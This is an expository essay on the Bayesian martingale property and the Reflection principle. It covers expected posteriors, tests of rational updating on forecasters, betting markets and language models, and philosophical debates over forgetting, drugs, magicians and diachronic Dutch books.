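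Kierland and colleagues also consider a case in which the installer might come up to a minute before 8. The morning then covers 241 of the 481 possible minutes, so it is the better bet. Yet there is a 480/481 probability that she will at some point regret choosing it. Near-certain regret is therefore no reason to reject a bet, and it would be odd if raising the probability of regret by the last 1/481 made it one.

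### Whose expectation?

In all these cases, the person averages her own possible future credences, and she doesn't know whether H is true. Someone who does know will expect her credence to drift.

Let p be her prior, let q be her posterior after an observation x, and let V be the variance of q by her own lights. By Bayes' theorem, P(x|H) = q(x) × P(x) / p. Averaging q over the outcomes, with the probabilities they have if H is true, gives

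E[q | H true] = E[q²] / p = p + V/p

because E[q²] = p² + V. The same steps for ¬H give E[q | H false] = p − V/(1 − p). For the coin that lands heads with chance 3/4 or 1/4, p is 0.5 and V after one toss is 0.0625. Her expected posterior is therefore 0.625 if H is true and 0.375 if it is false. She considers the two cases equally likely, so her own expectation is still 0.5.

The symmetry between 0.625 and 0.375 holds whenever two hypotheses start out equally probable, because the expected posterior of the true hypothesis is then the same whichever one is true. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, contrasts this with the familiar fact that, in standard Bayesian tests, evidence for a real effect accumulates much faster than evidence for the absence of one.

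Kreps (2014) also shows that the expected logarithm of the posterior for the true state, calculated using the probabilities that hold in that state, is never below the logarithm of its prior. This holds only on average. If H is true, one toss of the coin still has a 1/4 chance of lowering the agent's credence in H.

Now suppose an observer does not know whether H is true but has a different prior, r. If he and the agent agree on the likelihoods, he can weight the two conditional averages by r and 1 − r. He then expects her posterior to be

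p + (r − p) × V / [p(1 − p)]

The last factor is never more than 1, so he expects her to close some fraction of the gap between them. With a prior of 0.9, he expects one toss to bring her from 0.5 to 0.6, two tosses to bring her to 0.66, and conclusive evidence to bring her to 0.9. In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) prove a more general version for beliefs about a quantity. Under certain ordering conditions, Anne expects a more informative experiment to bring Bob's posterior mean closer to her own prior mean.

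Bob expects the same of Anne, so each thinks new evidence will probably persuade the other. This also bears on Yudkowsky's remark, because anyone who disagrees with a crowd should expect the crowd to drift towards their view, even if everyone in it updates perfectly.

### Tests on forecasters and markets

Augenblick and Rabin test whether people update rationally by comparing the squared movement of their credences with the fall in uncertainty, which should be equal on average. For a single change from p to q, the difference between the two is

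(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

This is positive when a credence moves back towards 1/2 and negative when it moves further away, so an average above zero means that credences tend to revert towards 1/2. Overreacting to evidence or neglecting one's prior produces too much movement. Underreacting to evidence produces too little, as does a strong enough confirmation bias.

A lot of movement in a single history can be suspicious. If the prior is 0.5 and the question will eventually be settled, the expected total squared movement is 0.25, so a total of 5 or more has a probability of at most 5%. Augenblick and Rabin lower that cutoff to 2.69 by also bounding the variance. Little movement in a single history proves nothing. For example, if the minister stays in office, the forecaster's total movement over the ten months is only 0.016, although her initial uncertainty was 0.24.

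In a 2019 draft of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin apply the test to three large sets of data:

| Source of credences | Events | Movement ÷ uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 291 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, an algorithm that gives win probabilities during baseball games | 11,753 | 0.931 |
| Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, during sports matches | 286,257 | 1.046 |

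The volunteers' credences moved 20% too much. Sluggish updating would have made them move too little, so these data don't support Yudkowsky's complaint, at least as a claim about the average forecaster. Individual differences in excess movement also tended to persist. Among volunteers who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

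An average can hide errors in both directions, since the same forecaster could overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found this pattern in an experiment and in betting and financial markets.

The Betfair figure fell to 1.012 once Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. FanGraphs' estimates moved slightly too little. Its algorithm looks up how often teams won from similar positions in the past. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the estimates may move too little because the game has changed over the years, or because the algorithm uses information at one point and discards it at the next. They note that the algorithm is still well calibrated, meaning that when it gives teams a 70% chance, they win about 70% of the time.

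A failed test shows that something is wrong with the updating, the starting credences or the measurement of either, and further evidence is needed to tell which. The theorem is about a person's own expectation, whereas a test averages over what really happened, so even a perfect Bayesian can fail if her starting credences are wrong. Suppose she gives 60% to claims of a kind that turn out true 80% of the time. By the observer's formula, with r at 0.8, one toss of the coin will move her credence from 0.60 to about 0.65 on average.

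### Tests on language models

Several groups have used the same property to study large language models, where they first have to decide what counts as a credence. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a second model, GPT-4o, read each step of a model's written reasoning and rate the confidence it expressed from 0 to 1. They then fitted the line

change in credence = β₁ × prior + β₀ + error

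The score is the estimate of β₁, which should be zero for a Bayesian whose starting credences are sound. A positive score means that high credences tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a credence of 0.8 will on average gain 0.06 more in one step than a credence of 0.2.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question: forecasts, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions had positive scores. The mean score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. Telling the models to think critically made little difference, as the mean score across all the set-ups was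 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction.

In the forecasting task, larger scores went with less accurate predictions, which favours entrenchment over underconfident starting credences as the explanation for positive scores. A Bayesian who starts too close to 1/2 will tend to move away from it, which could also produce positive scores, but the movement should make her more accurate. He and colleagues did not find the link between larger scores and lower accuracy in the paper decisions. Their models also received no outside evidence while they reasoned, so the study doesn't show how they would respond to it.

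Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) did supply new evidence in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, where five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of chemical and biological experiments and saw the results after each batch. Another model read their reasoning and estimated the probability they gave to each ingredient being in the best combination. Both the regression and the movement test indicated overreaction at every stage. The first results moved the models' credences about three times as much as later results did.

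Akke and colleagues also found that noisy measurement can make a perfect Bayesian fail both tests. If the judge rates a credence too high, the prior looks too high and the next change too low, which pushes the slope below zero. The same noise adds spurious movement. When they simulated an ideal Bayesian agent and added noise of the size they estimated in their own data, the uncorrected slope was −0.035. They then corrected for the noise by using the credence from one step earlier to separate real differences from errors, and the slope became 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. The overreaction they report in the language models is what remained after such corrections.

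Noise of this kind can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, since it pushes the slope the other way, but it could account for some of the volunteers' excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that a forecaster at 50% would need random errors with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, which they thought implausibly large.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) checks the size of each update directly, by comparing the change in a model's odds with the change that its own likelihoods required. The models had up to about 15 billion parameters and were trained only to predict text. Larger models followed Bayes' theorem more closely, but all of them updated too little. In the ten models with detailed figures, the average change was between 30% and 48% of the required size. The three studies found entrenchment,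 overreaction and underreaction in different models doing different tasks, and none of these results describes language models in general.

### Coherence without accuracy

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions, so they could read the probability of each option directly from the model and did not need a judge. They told the model to answer the same question repeatedly, with all its earlier answers in view. Its own answers add no outside information, so if the model is coherent, its average probability for each option should stay the same from one answer to the next.

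With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues reduced the drift by starting the list with "seed" answers, which the model had given when asked the question separately. They reduced it further by training the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the results were:

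| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Asking once | 78.0% | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0% | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78.0% | 0.197 |
| Extra training and five seeds | 77.0% | 0.067 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between a model's confidence and its rate of success. Adding five seeds made the model's probabilities more stable and its answers more accurate, but it also increased the calibration error. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but does not ensure good calibration.

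An agent can pass these tests without learning anything. One that never changes its credences has a slope of zero, no movement and no fall in uncertainty. One that moves its credences up and down by fair random draws, regardless of the evidence, can also pass. Augenblick and Rabin ended each volunteer's record with the true outcome, entered as a credence of 0 or 1, because most volunteers had not recorded a final credence after the question was settled. This step also makes random movement easier to detect. If random draws have carried an agent to 90% on claims that are true only half the time, adding the outcomes will make its credences fall from 90% to 50% on average, and the test will register excess movement.

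A model that makes the same choices as a Bayesian may not reach them in a Bayesian way. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, studied a version of Gemma-2 9B trained to copy an ideal Bayesian assistant, which recommends flights by inferring what a traveller prefers. The model made the same recommendation as the assistant 84% of the time, and the researchers could decode approximate Bayesian credences from its internal activity. When they altered those credences, the model's recommendations only partly changed in the way expected if it were relying on them.

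## What the theorem assumes about the agent

The volunteers and language models in those tests often violated the averaging condition, but this does not refute the theorem, which is about conditional probabilities. An agent's present values of P(H|E) and P(H|¬E) average to her present P(H) even if she is about to be hypnotized. Whether the credences she actually ends up with also average to it depends on how she acquires them.

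### The reflection principle

Write P₀ for an agent's present credences and P₁ for her credences at some later time. The statistician Michael Goldstein in 1983 and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in 1984 proposed a rule connecting the two, which van Fraassen called Reflection:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

An agent who obeys Reflection treats her future self as an expert. If she learned only that she will be 80% confident of A tomorrow, she would become 80% confident of A now. Multiplying each possible future credence r by its probability and adding the results gives her current credence in A, which is the averaging condition. The averaging condition does not imply Reflection, because Reflection must hold for each r separately, while errors at different values of r can cancel in the average.

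Van Fraassen argued that anyone who conditionalizes must also satisfy Reflection. Weisberg (2007), in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, showed that this does not follow. Reflection depends on what an agent expects to do, and an agent who has always conditionalized might still suspect that she won't tomorrow. The derivation must assume that she is certain she will conditionalize, knows her credences now, and is certain she will know them later. Weisberg doubts that rationality requires such certainty about future self-knowledge.

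### Overlapping evidence

The derivation also requires the possible bodies of evidence to form a partition. Suppose an agent gives candidate A a 40% chance of winning an election, candidate B 40%, and a tie 20%. A friend who has seen the result will truthfully tell her either that A did not win or that B did not win. Conditionalizing on either statement raises her credence in a tie to 0.2 / 0.6, or one third, so she can be certain in advance that it will go up.

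The two statements overlap because both are true if there is a tie. But she learns which one her friend chose to make, and his two possible choices do not overlap. If he picks at random after a tie, the probability that he tells her A did not win is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the tie accounts for 0.1 of that. Her credence in a tie therefore stays at 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, as the theorem requires.

Overlap can also arise when an agent fails to notice that she has learned nothing. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, describe someone who will learn that a fair coin landed heads if it did, but will stay at 50% if it landed tails. Her expected credence in heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Normally she could work out that the coin landed tails from the fact that she is still uncertain. If she remembers how the set-up works and still stays at 50%, she must be unsure of her own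 credence. This is why Weisberg's derivation needs the assumption about self-knowledge.

### Qualified Reflection

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, keeps the principle but adds an escape clause. An agent should satisfy Reflection if two conditions hold for every body of evidence B that she might receive:

1. She is certain that her future credence in A given B will equal her present credence in A given B.
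2. She is certain that if she comes to be sure of B, then B is true.

The agent expects to conditionalize on true evidence. Briggs also assumes that the possible evidence forms a partition, that the agent knows her present credences, and that she can be certain conditionalizing is the right way to update. Reflection then follows from the rules of probability. If a body of evidence would bring her credence in A to r, her present credence in A conditional on that evidence is already r. Her present credence in A, given that she will end up at r, is a weighted average of these conditional credences, so it is also r.

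The mammogram example shows why the evidence has to be true. Suppose the woman will read her result in a letter, and there is a 5% chance that she will misread a negative result as positive. If she is certain of whatever she thinks she has read, her probability of ending up with a credence of 9.17% rises from 9.81% to 14.3%. Her expected credence in cancer is then about 1.4%, although her prior is 1%. She can avoid this by conditionalizing on "the letter looked positive to me", which allows for misreading, but she then has to be right about how the letter looked.

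The usual arguments for conditionalization also assume that whatever an agent becomes certain of is true. Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, credits Michael Rescorla with pointing this out.

### Forgetting

In an example from William Talbott, which Briggs retells, you are eating spaghetti for dinner. You know that you will eventually forget this meal and remember only that you have spaghetti about 10% of the time, so you are certain that your future credence in having eaten spaghetti tonight will be 0.1. Reflection requires you to adopt that credence now, while you are eating the spaghetti.

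The martingale result does not cover forgetting, because a filtration never loses information. Forgetting merges cells that observation had separated. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) amends Reflection to handle such losses. On this version, you should believe what you expect your future self would believe if she were also given the evidence that you have and she lacks. In the spaghetti example, your future self would agree with you if she were reminded of the spaghetti.

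Frank Arntzenius showed that the mere possibility of losing a memory can cause the same failure. In Briggs's version of his example, monks toss a fair coin to decide how to take you to Shangri-La. You go through the mountains if it lands heads and by sea if it lands tails. If you go by sea, the monks then replace your memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. Suppose you are on the mountain path and certain of it. When you arrive, your credence that you came through the mountains will drop to 1/2, even though nobody has tampered with your memory, because you would have the same memories if you had come by sea.

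Before the coin toss, your credence and your expected credence on arrival are both 1/2. The equality fails only once you are on the road, when you have information you will not be able to rely on later.

### Drugs and magicians

Bad judgment can also distort future credences. David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain she will take it should not now become 99% confident that she can fly. As Briggs points out, the case fails one of the two conditions however the drug works. Either the drug makes her overreact to her evidence, so she does not conditionalize, or it makes her certain of evidence that would justify her confidence but is not true.

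Few people can be certain that they will never make such mistakes, so Briggs also gives a rule for those who cannot. Let Dᵣ be the amount by which the agent expects a future credence of r to exceed what her evidence will support, on the supposition that she ends up at r. Then

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ

In the drug case, suppose that no possible evidence would justify 99% confidence that she can fly, and that her becoming that confident has no bearing on whether she can. Dᵣ is then 0.99 minus her present credence, and the formula returns her present credence. Learning that she will be 99% confident therefore leaves her credence unchanged.

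Patrick Maher gives the example of a magician, Persi, who will tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, and if he doesn't, he will guess. He is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he reports heads, your credence in heads ought to be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, but it will be 1. So Dᵣ is 0.05, and your present credence in heads, given that you will become certain of heads, should be 0.95.

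Now suppose Persi speaks faster when he is guessing, and you could notice this but won't. With probability 0.45 he reports heads slowly, and your certainty is justified. With probability 0.05 he reports heads quickly, and your credence should be 0.5. The expected excess is again (0.45 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.05. The correction is the same whether you expect a small error every time or a large error occasionally.

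Briggs acknowledges that the rule follows from the probability calculus, and compares its usefulness to that of Bayes' theorem, which also breaks a hard calculation into easier parts. The agent still has to estimate how wrong she will be.

Persi also shows how an agent can satisfy the averaging condition while violating Reflection. He will make you certain of heads half the time and certain of tails the other half, so your expected credence in heads equals your prior of 0.5. You will be overconfident in both cases, but the errors cancel in the average.

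Some people will dislike one consequence of Qualified Reflection. In a case like one Luc Bovens suggested, a scientist at a small-town university has what looks like strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and that they are right to. It seems wrong for her to give up the hypothesis before any contrary evidence arrives. Briggs replies that if she expects to respond correctly to true evidence that is not misleading, she should lower her credence now. I think this reply is less harsh than it sounds, because the record of other small-town scientists is evidence she already has.

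### Revised likelihoods

An agent can also change her credence by rethinking what her old evidence meant. With the earlier coin, whose chance of heads is 3/4 if H is true and 1/4 if it is false, one head takes her from 1/2 to 0.75. She then decides that she was wrong about the second figure, and that the chance of heads if H is false is really 1/2. Her credence falls to

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6

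although she has observed nothing new. Conditionalization cannot produce this change, since it takes the likelihoods as given.

If she had been unsure about the chance from the start, she could have included that uncertainty in her prior. Suppose she had given probability 1/2 to each figure, independently of H. After one head her credence in H would be 2/3. She would now give probability 4/9 to the figure of 1/4, and 5/9 to the figure of 1/2. Finding out which is right would take her to 0.75 or 0.6, and

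4/9 × 0.75 + 5/9 × 0.6 = 2/3

so the theorem holds again. What looked like a change of mind about the evidence has become an ordinary update on a further fact.

This repair works only for possibilities she has thought of. Suppose the original coin lands heads ten times in a row, bringing her credence in H to 99.998%, and it then occurs to her for the first time that the coin might have two heads. If she decides she should have given this a prior of 1% and split the remaining 99% equally between H and the old alternative, her credence in H drops to about 74%. Her earlier expected posterior could not have accounted for this drop, because she had assigned no probability to a hypothesis she had never considered.

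If she had reserved some credence for "something else", she would still have needed the probability of a run of heads given "something else" to update on that run. She could not have worked out that probability without knowing what the something else was. Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* lists acquiring new concepts among the kinds of learning that fall outside the standard model.

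### Mathematical uncertainty

The rules of probability require an agent to be certain of every logical truth, which excludes ordinary uncertainty about mathematics. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that the billionth decimal digit of π is even. A calculation would prove or refute this claim, so a perfectly coherent agent would already have a credence of 1 or 0. The theorem holds trivially for a perfectly coherent agent, because the calculation cannot change her credence.

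A real person about to calculate the digit seems to be in the same position as someone about to look at a tossed coin. She thinks her credence is equally likely to become 1 or 0, so her expected credence is 0.5. However, the standard proof does not apply to her, because it adds up the probabilities of different possible worlds, and the digit is the same in all of them.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) recovers a version of the theorem for reasoners of this kind. It describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day after day as it computes. The probabilities serve as prices in an imaginary market, where traders buy and sell shares that pay 1 if a statement is true. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

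One consequence is a theorem called "no expected net update". It applies to any list of statements that a computer can generate efficiently, one for each day, with a later date assigned to each day. As the days go on, the difference between the algorithm's probability for the day's statement and its expectation of its own probability on the later date tends to zero. If the probabilities, treated as market prices, kept drifting in a direction that the algorithm could predict, a trader could exploit the drift forever.

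This guarantee holds only in the limit. On any particular day, the algorithm's expected future probability may still differ from its current one, and the theorem gives no bound on how long the difference takes to become small. The algorithm is also far too slow to use in practice.

### Infinitely many outcomes

When an observation has infinitely many possible outcomes, the theorem needs countable additivity. Some Bayesians, including Bruno de Finetti, have required only that probabilities add up over finitely many exclusive possibilities. In *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996) showed that an agent who follows this weaker rule can sometimes design an experiment that is certain to raise her credence in a hypothesis.

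Suppose a machine will print a positive whole number. If H is true, it prints 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. If H is false, every number is equally likely. Each number must then have probability zero, since infinitely many equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1. Finite additivity allows this, but countable additivity forbids it, because the zeros add up to zero although the machine is certain to print something.

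The agent's prior in H is 1/2. If the machine prints 3, she becomes certain of H, because 3 had a positive probability if H is true and zero probability if H is false. The same holds for every other number. So her probability for H is 1/2 now, and she is certain that it will soon be 1. The weighted sum in the theorem still equals 1/2, but the weights add up to 1/2 instead of 1, so the sum is no longer an average.

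Good's result about free evidence fails here too. At a credence of 0.5, the earlier bet on H is worth −£5 to the agent, so she would decline it. But she would accept it after seeing any number, so by her current credence it would be worth paying up to £5 not to look.

### The betting argument

Van Fraassen defended Reflection without exceptions. He argued that anyone who violates it will accept a series of bets, made at different times, that together lose money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a series a diachronic Dutch book, and David Lewis had already used one to defend conditionalization.

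The magician shows how the argument works. Your credence in heads, given that Persi will make you certain of it, is 0.95.

1. Before Persi speaks, a bookie pays you £95 for a ticket that pays £100 if the coin landed heads. The sale is called off unless you become certain of heads.
2. He also offers an even bet, in which he pays you £2.50 if you become certain of heads and you pay him £2.50 if you don't. This is fair, since you give each a probability of 1/2.
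3. If you do become certain of heads, he sells you an identical ticket for £100, which now seems a fair price.

You lose £2.50 whether or not Persi convinces you of heads. If he does, you lose £5 on the tickets and win £2.50 on the side bet. If he doesn't, you lose £2.50 on the side bet.

Briggs replies that a sure loss can reveal either incoherence or mere self-doubt, the suspicion that one's own credences will be incoherent over time. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails will pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads and 60p for another that pays £1 on tails. Those bets lose 20p in every possible world, whatever she believes there, so her credences are incoherent. The bets against a violator of Reflection lose in every world where her credences lead her to accept them, but they would make money in some other worlds. Briggs says that these bets reveal only self-doubt,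 which someone who may be drugged tomorrow ought to have.

Rescorla agrees that the argument fails but rejects this explanation. He follows Anna Mahtani, who considered a version of Reflection restricted to agents who will know what their future credences are. That version is no more plausible than the unrestricted one, because the person who takes LSQ might know exactly how confident the drug has made her. Yet she would count as irrational under Briggs's test for violating it.

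Rescorla's own objection is that the bookie has to know your credences infallibly. Suppose Persi convinces you of heads, but the bookie wrongly thinks he has not and never sells you the second ticket. If the coin landed tails, you keep the £95, win the side bet, and finish £97.50 ahead. Rescorla proves a more general result for cases where the agent and bookie become certain of the same piece of evidence, which may be false. In such cases, the bookie cannot guarantee a loss for an agent who obeys the rules of probability and conditionalizes, even if she violates Reflection, but he can for an agent who plans to update in any other way.

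Rescorla's result also helps explain what is wrong with your bets on Persi. A bookie who knew in advance how much you would trust Persi could profit just by listening to Persi's report, without finding out your credences. You would lose money because you overreact to Persi, and foreseeing the overreaction is not a further mistake.

Zollman and Dorst think Rescorla's point about self-knowledge settles less than it seems to. If an agent is known to act reliably on her credences, her bets reveal those credences to her as well as to the bookie. In two of the three betting set-ups they consider, she must either use this information to correct herself or remain open to a sure loss. She can keep violating Reflection only if her actions don't reliably follow her credences, and Zollman and Dorst leave open what coherence requires of such an agent.

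Pettigrew proves a weaker principle with a betting argument that doesn't assume the agent's evidence is true. Under this principle, her present credences must be some weighted average of the credences she might have later. Huttegger derived the same condition without bets. The weights need not be her own probabilities for ending up with each set of credences, so the principle does not imply Reflection. Your credences about Persi's coin satisfy it, since 0.5 is halfway between 0 and 1.

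Someone who is certain to take LSQ violates even this weaker principle, because all her possible future credences that she can fly are 0.99. Today she would sell for a penny a ticket that pays £1 if she can fly, and tomorrow she would buy it back for 98p, losing 97p. She can avoid this loss by refusing the drug or by keeping away from bookies after taking it. Believing today that she can fly would also protect her from this particular pair of bets, but that protection is a poor reason to believe she can fly.
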